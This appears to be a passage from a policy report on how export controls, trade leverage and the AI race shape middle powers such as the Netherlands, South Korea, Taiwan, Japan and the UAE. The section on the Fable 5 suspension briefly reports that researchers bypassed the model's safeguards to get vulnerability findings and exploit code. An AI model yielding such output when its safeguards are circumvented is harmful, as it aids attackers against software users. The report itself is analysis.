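The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could hurt much more. It would further restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to Chinese customers and the servicing of machines they already have. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was adding the bill to the annual defence authorization act and that the Dutch and French governments strongly opposed it.

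Dutch policy looks more like alignment with the United States than an attempt to slow the race. ASML sends nearly all its EUV machines to the United States and East Asia, where chipmakers use them to make chips for the leading American developers. A government worried about racing in general would want to limit those sales too. ASML has also invested €1.7 billion in Mistral, a competitor in the race, and the two companies are developing European computing capacity for training models. No American measure penalizes either company for this.

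Dutch and Japanese officials have their own security concerns, and their opposition to the MATCH Act could be as much about who sets export controls as about how much to sell. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, even if they have not affected American ones. Both countries now have licensing offices and lists of controlled machines that they could use to enforce a general limit if one existed, but they built this system to keep China behind, so its existence is poor evidence that they would use it against their other customers.

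### Leverage and the states that both powers court

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why trade gives some states power over others. Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each newcomer gains by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

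The November chip rule requires suppliers to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, and it lets the American government refuse a licence based on what the suppliers find. The United States also has some control over ASML's chokepoint, because the company's EUV machines contain important parts made in California. So even when a state in this report holds a stage of the supply chain, it may not be free to decide who can use it.

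China also has leverage, most obviously through its export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. The consultants Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, point to Chinese retaliation against South Korean companies after Seoul accepted an American missile-defence system, and against Australian and Japanese companies after other political disputes. Beijing also warned in May 2025 that companies enforcing American restrictions on Huawei chips might be breaking Chinese law. A trading state may therefore face punishment for siding with Washington, but these examples give it no reason to fear punishment for training a large model.

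Some states can bargain with both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical ability and diplomatic flexibility to be useful to each side. Its cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, align with one side on selected issues, and offer to set or certify rules that both sides can accept.

Competition between Washington and Beijing for such states makes it harder to penalize them. If Washington punished Singapore for building a frontier model, Beijing could offer chips or models on easier terms, much as Japan and Russia undercut American conditions on Vietnam's reactors. But Washington has the advantage while American-designed chips remain better and China is short of its own. All three of Tran's cases signed the San Francisco Declaration. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and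 International Studies told Okun and Viterale that Washington's message to companies wanting the best American chips is "you can't have Chinese customers, period".

The same declaration doesn't name China, and a South Korean newspaper's source described it as aimed at no particular country. That wording lets a government join and still tell Beijing that it hasn't taken sides. Beijing seems unconvinced, since a foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about the agreement said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

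### Whether the open world economy still exists

Solingen's theory assumes a highly integrated world economy in which governments that behave well can expect access to markets. A critic could say that these conditions no longer hold. The United States has raised tariffs on both rivals and allies, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing extended their tariff truce only until 10 January 2027. If good behaviour no longer secures access to markets, the prospect of trade can't give governments a reason for restraint.

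Trade still matters to these states, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on a few American chip buyers. Exporters in these states have as much to lose from exclusion as South Korean exporters did under Park Chung Hee in the 1970s, and probably more.

Market access has become much more political, though, which affects the theory in two opposite ways. The nuclear-era penalties were mild, but governments now openly treat economic policy as part of national security, and the United States can tie chips, tariffs and investment to a partner's conduct in a single negotiation. If Washington wanted to punish a frontier AI programme, it would have better tools than it had against most nuclear programmes.

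US threats may also be less effective. A threatened penalty works only if the target expects to escape it by complying. Japan and South Korea, both treaty allies, got their tariffs down to 15% in 2025 only after promising to invest $550 billion and $350 billion in the United States. Singapore signed a declaration on secure supply chains and faced a new licensing rule the same week. If a government expects to be penalized whatever it does, P in the earlier inequality shrinks, because P is the extra cost of going ahead.

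Nationalism abroad could also strengthen inward-looking coalitions at home, and a frontier model is appealing as a national champion. The critic is right about that danger, even though countries still trade a great deal.

### What would turn the reward into a penalty

The existing measures differ from nuclear-era penalties mainly in what a country or company has to do to avoid them:

| Measure | Who bears the cost | How to avoid it |
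|---|---|---|
| US nuclear export law of the late 1970s | Buyers without full safeguards | Accept full inspection |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Most countries outside the closest allies | Buy fewer chips or meet American security conditions |
| US data-centre rule, 2026 | Data centres with large Chinese customers | Drop those customers or get a licence |
| US licences for five countries, 2026 | Buyers without an American parent | Satisfy Washington that chips won't reach China |
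| Dutch and Japanese tool controls | Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers | No promise about AI is enough |

Argentina and Brazil came off export-control lists after they gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. Under current rules, a country would gain nothing by giving up frontier AI.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI could quickly change how trading partners respond to its pursuit. If both countries accepted a ceiling, a South Korean or French model above it would undermine the agreement, so each power would have a reason to stop the other's friends as well as its own. American officials could base the licence condition on the size of a training run instead of the customer's nationality. This might need new legislation, because even the present rule appears to stretch the bureau's authority over computing services, according to WilmerHale's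 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Chinese cooperation would matter because an American embargo alone might send a determined buyer to Huawei. If both countries refused to sell, the penalty would hardly need to include a fine or a tariff. The earlier state with an even chance of losing access expected its programme to bring 4 a year at a cost of 3. If the embargo cut the programme's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected benefit would fall to 1 and the state would stay out.

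The two governments are far from such an agreement. In Manhattan in September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up a system to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). The warning system was still not in operation a few days later.

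Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no AI commitment in its account of the leaders' joint declaration. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that this would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that he also expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports.

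Testing models before release could eventually lead to shared limits, since governments need some way to measure what they are limiting. A warning system and a rule about military decisions wouldn't give either power a reason to stop third countries from building frontier AI.

Washington could also turn against a partner's programme without any deal with Beijing, probably because of concerns about leakage. Mistral releases the weights of some of its models, and a partner that did the same with a frontier model would make it available to everyone, including Chinese users. The San Francisco Declaration covers theft and illicit transfer, so it doesn't forbid this, but an American government that licenses the rental of 750 chips might well object. It could then demand that the partner keep its weights closed, but the partner could still train the model.

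## How fear of losing access to foreign AI affects the choice

The American government hasn't punished its partners for training frontier models, but in June 2026 it cut off their access to the newest models they were renting. A state that has decided to abstain may worry more about losing access than about any penalty for building, because abstention protects its growth only as long as someone else keeps supplying the AI.

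Suppliers can also raise their prices once a country's firms have reorganized around their product, though open-weight models limit how much. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar economy, using AI added $30 billion a year. If open-weight models preserved 80% of that, closed models would be worth at most $6 billion a year more, and competition between American companies would probably keep the extra charge below that.

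A country that supplies AI could also attach political conditions to access, with no clear limit on what it demands. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, worries that a country with far better AI than everyone else could demand land, a military base or a natural resource, and that its customers would have little economic leverage to refuse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a milder example. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling 35 governments that they couldn't combine Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organization, but the draft didn't name China, so the wording could also cover a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters couldn't establish whether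 the State Department would send the letter.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organizations for cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

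Officials gave no detailed reason in their letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. This is the company's own account, and it had a lot of money at stake in the dispute. If it is right, foreigners lost access to Fable 5 because of an ability that was also available to them in a Chinese model.

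American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners in the same cyberdefence programme waited. The US government lifted its export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. None of the commitments Anthropic listed would protect foreign customers from another suspension.

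Other companies faced similar pressure. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, but objected that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

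The interruption probably did little direct damage to foreign economies. It lasted nineteen days, about 5% of a year, and users lost only what Fable 5 could do that Anthropic's older models couldn't. In the earlier example, a state would build its own model only if it thought its chance of keeping access was below two-thirds, and one short interruption is hardly reason to think the chance is that low.

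More worryingly for other governments, the order showed that Washington could end their access in an evening, by private letter, without distinguishing allies from rivals. It's hard to say how much this should lower their estimate of future access. The order also cut off American customers, which gave both Anthropic and the administration a strong reason to settle quickly. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans, and the government could then keep it in force for much longer.

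The European Commission responded cautiously. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. In late June the EU nevertheless joined Pax Silica, which France had initially opposed. On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings notes that the public commitment had shrunk since the Commission announced the plan in February 2025. Budgets change slowly, but European governments don't seem to have expected to lose access soon.

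European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told reporters that American models could disappear at any time, and that Europe should develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued, in effect, that Europe couldn't compete with a model like Fable 5. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment, backed by credible trade threats.

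### What the nuclear abstainers got in return

States that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were offered more in return than states without frontier AI are offered now. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how that offer came about. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would only stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Non-nuclear states, including American and Soviet allies, objected that they would be accepting permanent inferiority for nothing. The superpowers then revised the draft, and Article IV of the final text committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses. Many of the states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons also had a security guarantee, usually through an alliance.

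Historians dispute how far this was an exchange. Dane Swango argues that the United States didn't think it had committed itself to helping the states that signed, and it went on sharing technology with some that hadn't. Several statistical studies find that countries which received civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons. Stafford and Trager rely on other work by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, which finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join once suppliers made it conditional on joining, after 1974. The offer therefore seems to have persuaded some states to sign, but it may not have reduced their desire for the bomb.

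Offering states access to AI in return for not building frontier models would be harder than making the same offer for nuclear technology. If the supplier cuts a country off, a power reactor can keep running until it needs new fuel, whereas access to a rented model can end immediately. Nuclear exporters could also supply technology for generating electricity while withholding warheads, but a Dutch company that rents a frontier model wants the same technology its government would be agreeing not to build.

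An equivalent promise would have to include the newest models, on the same day and at the same price as for American customers. Leicht calls this commercial access parity. In an emergency, Washington would have to give notice and reasons before suspending access, and couldn't treat allied users worse than American ones. In place of the nuclear umbrella, the partner's armed forces and cyberdefenders would need access to models like Mythos 5. A cautious government would also want something it could keep if the promise failed, such as a copy of the weights in a data centre it controlled. American officials would probably resist that, since anyone who stole the copy could remove its safeguards.

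Even a generous promise of access might not convince a partner state. A company can't promise to disobey its own government, and an American president can't guarantee what the next one will do. The partner might also become less important to the United States, which could give even the president who made the promise a reason to break it.

### Why sharing technology can hold a bargain together

Stafford and Trager ask when a leading state would keep such a promise with nobody to enforce it. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but its model is the clearest treatment of the problem. Two states, a leader and a laggard, play the same round again and again:

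1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery.
2. The research may also cause an accident, which hurts both states.
3. A discovery that extends the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round and the loser loses.
4. If there is no breakthrough, the leader can give the laggard some of its earlier discoveries.

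Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. If both states have the same discovery, they split its value, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets its full value.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, the sharing ends for good and they go back to competing.

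In the paper's main example, research succeeds in 40% of rounds and a discovery is worth 0.9 a round, or 0.45 to each state once they share it. At the paper's discount rate, 0.45 a round is worth about 8.6 in total. A laggard that does its own research can therefore expect to gain about 0.4 × 8.6 = 3.4 from each round of it, while spending 1 and losing an expected 0.25 to accidents it may cause. Research is worthwhile even with no hope of winning the race, so the laggard won't drop out by itself. Under the bargain, it gets the same 3.4 without the research spending or accident losses, because the leader makes discoveries at the same rate. The laggard gives up only the chance to reach the breakthrough first.

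The leader could pay the laggard money instead of sharing. The laggard would then learn nothing while the leader pulled ahead. If a laggard that fell far enough behind would give up anyway, the leader could eventually stop paying without restarting the race. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume research shortly before the payments ended. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so they never make the deal. Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly, since the laggard then expects to collect for a long time. In some cases where discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off, only sharing works.

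The leader keeps its promise to share because the laggard might otherwise resume the race. Sharing keeps the laggard from falling further behind, so it could restart from the same distance as before.

The size of the gap matters for the same reason. In the example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader does better by breaking the deal. Keeping one more discovery to itself is worth about 8.6 to the leader, while it would lose at most 5 from the laggard's accidents and the laggard probably won't catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

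Surprisingly, a larger penalty for losing the race can help preserve a deal not to race. When the paper cuts that penalty from 4 to 1 per round, the leader breaks the deal however large or small its lead, because it has too little to fear from losing.

The gap between the two states doesn't always have to be in the middle range to prevent a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any offer. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share with even a very distant laggard to stop it from causing them. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the two states race whatever the gap. This last outcome is a serious possibility for AI, since most of its uses are ordinary commercial ones.

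### States that are far behind

Renting a model is closer to receiving payments than to receiving technology. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could let a laggard use its technology without revealing how it works. They don't analyse this case separately, but it seems to have the same problem as payments. A country that only rents doesn't learn to build models, and the engineers who might have built them will probably find work elsewhere. After several years the country may be unable to resume the race, so the supplier has less reason to keep providing access as promised.

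Most second-tier states also fall outside the Goldilocks range. The superpowers made concessions in the late 1960s partly because American intelligence had judged several of the objecting countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. The Netherlands poses no similar threat in AI. France might, but Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said after the June suspension that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. The United States would gain little by offering concessions in return for restraint from a country that can't win the AI race.

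The model has only one leader, but a real government that lost access to American AI could turn to Chinese AI. The model also leaves out open-weight releases, through which laggards already get the leaders' older discoveries without having to show restraint in return. This removes much of the economic reason for laggards to do their own research. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

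The model also assumes that the laggard's only threat is to resume research. Although the Dutch government can't credibly threaten to win the race, it could threaten to cut off the supply of chipmaking machines that the leader needs to keep competing.

### Trading chips for access

The research group Forethought wants middle powers to keep supplying chips and equipment to the United States in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It thinks the United States would agree because it needs their help to stay ahead of China. If the United States refused, Forethought thinks middle powers should be willing to sell to China instead.

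Forethought accepts that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. The states with the most to withhold may also be the least able to make the threat. Taiwan can hardly threaten to side with China, which claims it. South Korea depends on American troops, and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain important American parts. Brookings advises against using these positions as leverage because that would invite the confrontation middle powers are trying to avoid.

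Even if Washington agreed, it might change its mind once it had a decisive lead. Forethought suggests that partners could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This would work only if Washington believed that a partner would attack the most powerful country in the world, which might also be that partner's protector.

A more ordinary version of the plan is for middle powers to host data centres for American AI companies in return for access. Leicht prefers this too, and would make the deals with the companies rather than the US government, so that they would lobby Washington for their foreign customers. The June suspension only partly supports this idea. Anthropic negotiated to restore access, but had to obey the order first. It also asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access in all regions, according to The Indian Express's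 *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, so it made no difference where the servers were.

These deals encourage abstention, and Forethought advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up. But the deals don't slow the race, because a partner that secures its access by supplying chips and data centres has promised not to withhold them, and American developers can use them to go faster.

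### Specializing, aligning and hedging

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. It advises countries to specialize, align, share or hedge to gain more control over how they use AI, and they could follow most of this advice without racing for frontier AI.

Specializing in one part of the supply chain gives a state some bargaining power, but only while its customers can't replace what it supplies. Aligning with one of the two powers is cheaper, though the June order applied equally to close allies.

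Hedging, which means using AI from several countries, doesn't depend on anyone's promise. A hospital that can switch to another model within a day loses little when one supplier disappears. But running several systems costs more, and security services may object to Chinese ones. If the State Department ever enforced the terms in its draft letter, Washington might also object to governments joining Chinese-led projects.

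### Pooling capacity

Under the Brookings proposal, Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share computing centres, testing, some datasets and selected training runs, and each country would build its own applications on top. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system. According to the proposal, cheap Chinese open-weight models have weakened the commercial case for producing another general-purpose model. It also recommends against competing with China on price in robotics, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

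The programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding sources could provide only tens of billions. Brookings hopes that government purchasing can fill some of the gap, because EU public authorities already buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Binding orders would give companies revenue they could borrow against, as airlines' early orders did for Airbus. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, is the discouraging precedent, because it had little capital and no one was responsible for a product.

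Pooling would reduce the harm from a cut-off, but states would still depend on US chips. Japan's Noetra project, which the Brookings proposal would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The US government could restrict their sale, so Brookings suggests keeping stocks of chips and open-weight models as a fallback.

The Brookings design would add industrial developers but no new contender for the general-purpose frontier. However, the shared training runs would give members much of the organization they would need for a frontier programme, and another suspension of access might persuade them to start one.

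### A joint frontier programme

Leicht estimates that building a frontier model together would cost several allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, rising by around $100 billion for every six months of delay. He thinks it would take roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. His ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, though he suspects Britain, South Korea and Japan would prefer their own deals with Washington. Governments would have to treat the model like a warplane, which they buy without expecting a profit.

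He doubts it will happen. No finance ministry wants to borrow for a speculative project without a business case, and the United States could stop it by withholding chips. It could also withhold coding agents, the AI tools that now write much of the software at frontier laboratories. Leicht proposes responding with a threat to cut off Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, but this threat has the same weaknesses as Forethought's.

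The cost alone wouldn't rule the project out. The proposed members produce roughly $35 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year is about 0.35% of their output, close to the cost in the earlier example. Suppose pooling doubled the chance of success to two in five and the other numbers stayed the same. The project would then be worth its cost if members thought their chance of keeping access was below about 88%. If open-weight models preserved 80% of the gain from use, that threshold would fall to about 38%.

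Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether open models will keep up with closed ones. Leicht expects open models, now about four months behind, to fall further behind because their developers learn by studying the best closed models, and companies are starting to restrict access to those. Brookings expects cheap models close to the frontier to remain important. A government that agrees with Leicht has a much stronger reason to build its own models.

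A joint programme would add a third major contender to the race, even if its members wanted only insurance. It might also bring them close enough to the frontier for the United States to offer to share technology if they stopped, an offer no member could expect alone. They would then have to shut down a project that had already cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, while keeping enough of its staff and chips to restart it.

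## Who gains from the AI race in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the UAE

South Korea and Japan would be obvious members of a joint frontier programme, and companies and ministries that came to depend on it would resist any deal to close it. Many already depend on the race among other countries. Solingen used South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to show how coalitions built on trade turn away from nuclear weapons, so examining their interests in AI keeps the countries the same while changing the technology. The UAE is also a trading hub, but unlike the other three it takes part in the AI race mainly by paying for data centres and buying shares in the competing companies.

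### Chips and the South Korean budget

Semiconductors made up 51.8% of South Korea's exports in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Chip exports had more than tripled in a year, to $63 billion. The trade ministry attributed the rise to demand for high-bandwidth memory and data-centre storage, and to higher memory prices. Car exports fell slightly, to $6.2 billion.

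The effect on South Korea's whole economy is also large. Computers, electronics and optical equipment, the category that includes chips, averaged 7.5% of GDP from 2022 to 2025 but reached 20.7% in the first half of 2026, according to *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'* (이, 2026). Part of that rise comes from higher memory prices, so the share could shrink quickly if prices fell. In February the Bank of Korea forecast growth of 2.0% for 2026 and 1.8% for 2027. By late November it had raised those forecasts to 3.9% and 4.1%.

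The boom also funds government spending. The 2027 budget proposal raised spending by 12.8%, yet the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, expected the deficit to fall to about 0.1% of GDP and public debt to fall from 51.6% to 48.3% (speech reported by 김 in *박홍근 "2027년 예산, 잠재성장률 높이고 K자형 양극화 완화 중점*). Nuclear programmes widened deficits, which gave finance ministries reason to dislike them. South Korea's budget officials, however, can raise spending and reduce the debt ratio in the same year because other countries are buying AI hardware.

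South Korea will put 162.3 trillion won of extra tax revenue, much of it from the chip boom, into a new Future Fund. The government planned to spend 45.4 trillion won of this in 2027 on young people, growth industries, the regions and education. The main opposition party wanted to repay debt instead, and in December the two sides compromised on a fund with tighter parliamentary control (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027*, 2026). Both the spending and the debt repayment depend on the chip revenue. The fund also gives people who have never worked for Samsung or SK Hynix a reason to want the AI boom to continue.

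### South Korea's attempt at a frontier model

South Korea doesn't need its own model to sell chips to other countries' AI companies, but its government wants one. In June 2025 it launched a competition among companies to build national models with about 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. The science ministry eliminated Motif from the competition the same month and kept the three teams named in the title.

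Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung admitted that the gap with the frontier had widened since Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April. The ministry kept the competition for industry-specific models and designed a second, much larger project. Nam (2026) explains in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the state would buy 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of equity, possibly in a company set up for the purpose. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data.

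Officials describe the aim in different ways. The ministry wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, which would mean catching up. President Lee Jae-myung told parliament in November that the aim was top performance worldwide (박, *李대통령 "미래 성장동력에 과감히 투자…R&D에 39조5000억원*). Park, the budget minister, argued that other countries were borrowing to invest in AI, that the winner would take the market, and that catching up later would take several times the effort. This is an argument for racing because it depends on what others might do first.

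The spending is modest for such an argument, at about 0.6% of the 2027 budget. South Korea earned more than that from two days of chip exports in November. On the cautious assumption that each new chip is four times as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its peak speed, the 10,000 chips would take about a year to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4, a model from July 2025. That is unlikely to be enough to lead, but it might be enough to keep up with Chinese developers, since Kimi K2 Thinking came close to Grok 4 with far less compute.

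The ministry's priorities are also nearly the reverse of those that Ding's history of technology supports. Its 2027 budget proposal included 5.6 trillion won for top models and related technology but only 1.9 trillion for AI services and use, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The 1.9 trillion includes a free national chatbot for up to 10 million daily users. Parliament approved the proposed AI total of 9.4 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

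### Which South Korean firms want a national model

Cloud companies, telecom companies and AI startups have the clearest interest in the programme, since the government would provide or help pay for chips they would otherwise have to buy themselves. Ryu said the companies in the first competition told the ministry that reaching the frontier would take pooled resources. This is the ministry's account, and the companies had reason to favour more government spending on their industry.

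Companies have been less eager to say what they would contribute. The frontier project requires private money to match the state's, and an opposition legislator, Park Jeong-ha, put the private share at 11 trillion won. He worried that a company with so much capital would have a monopoly and that the government would press firms to invest in it. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered that an open call for applicants and a switch from grants to equity would prevent favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). In October, 유 (2026) still found it unclear what companies could gain by joining (*4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*).

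South Korean companies are committing their own resources to a smaller project. In September, a group led by Naver Cloud won a government contract to build a national cybersecurity model. The government is lending the group up to 256 Nvidia chips, while Naver and LG are supplying more than 4,200 of their own, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The 32 members include telecom and power companies and a security institute for the financial sector, and many of them would use the finished model. They can see the gain from using it, whereas the gain from owning a general frontier model is still a government forecast.

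Samsung and SK Hynix have less to gain from the frontier model than from the government's largest AI plans. Ten thousand chips are a tiny order for companies that supply memory to the whole world, and about four-fifths of the state's money would go to buy hardware designed by an American company. Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, reports that in June the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group appeared beside Lee and the finance minister at the announcement of three regional mega-projects costing 1,558 trillion won. The projects cover chips, AI data centres and "physical AI" (robots and other machines that use AI). They would cost about 330 times as much as the state's stake in the frontier model, though over a longer period and presumably with a great deal of private money.

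SK has a stake in both American and South Korean AI. It owns SK Hynix, which sells memory to American AI companies, and SK Telecom, which is competing to build a national model. If the national model fails, the group can still expect to do very well from its sales to American companies.

### Taiwan sells to the race without running in it

Taiwan depends on AI hardware even more than South Korea does. Electronic components, together with communications and computing products, made up nearly 80% of its exports in the first nine months of 2026, according to UA.News' *DBS maintains Taiwan GDP growth forecast at 11.6% this year*. The economy grew 8.76% in 2025, and the government expects it to grow 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate in almost half a century. Reuters' *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate in nearly fifty years* attributes the growth mainly to demand for AI.

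Taiwan's national language model, TAIDE, is a small project. The National Science and Technology Council started it in 2023 with a budget of about $7 million, and the developers adapted open models from Meta and later Google instead of training one from scratch. It is meant to give public bodies and companies a system that handles Taiwanese language and facts properly, which they could not be sure of getting from a Chinese model. Taiwan has the engineers and money for a larger attempt, but TSMC and the server makers would gain very little from one because their customers are already building the frontier models.

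Taiwan's official forecasts also give unusually direct evidence of how the government would view limits on AI. The statistics agency listed stricter US AI regulation among the risks to growth in 2027, along with American export controls, tariffs and financing costs (Wagner (2026), in *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*). Solingen had few records of this kind for nuclear decisions. The agency was forecasting rather than recommending policy, but a government that had this forecast would need a very good reason to support the regulation.

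Ordinary Taiwanese savers are invested in the boom too. Shares and mutual funds make up nearly 30% of households' financial assets, and the stock market rose about 70% between January and the autumn.

### Japan's smaller stake

Japan earns less from the race relative to the size of its economy. In 2024 semiconductors and other electronic parts made up roughly 6% of its exports and chipmaking machines about 4%, compared with about a sixth for cars. Japanese companies gain from the AI boom by selling machines and materials to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

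In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Much of this is for manufacturing, including Rapidus, a young company that hopes to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. For AI itself, Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies, and pays for Japanese-language models for government services. Its planned Noetra project would have more than twice as many Nvidia chips as South Korea's frontier project, though the chips' generation will also matter. Stanford's count of notable models from 2025 included none from Japan, Taiwan or the UAE.

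The Japanese government mostly wants AI to be adopted. Its AI plan of December 2025 aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Because the workforce is shrinking, employers need automation more urgently than they need a Japanese rival to OpenAI.

SoftBank, one of Japan's best-known technology groups, has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. It also develops Japanese-language models, so it could gain from a domestic programme, but a Japanese model that took business from OpenAI would reduce the value of its larger investment.

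Japan's finance ministry is the most likely opponent of a costly national AI programme, because the country's public debt is more than twice its annual output and it has no windfall from chips as large as South Korea's.

### The UAE as an investor

The UAE makes no advanced chips, so its exports gain little directly from the hardware boom, but it supplies money, land and energy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture, and has also bought shares in frontier developers. At home, G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI's use on the Abu Dhabi campus that the UAE and American governments announced in 2025. State funds and the companies they control provide much of the money, so no single public figure is comparable with the South Korean budget.

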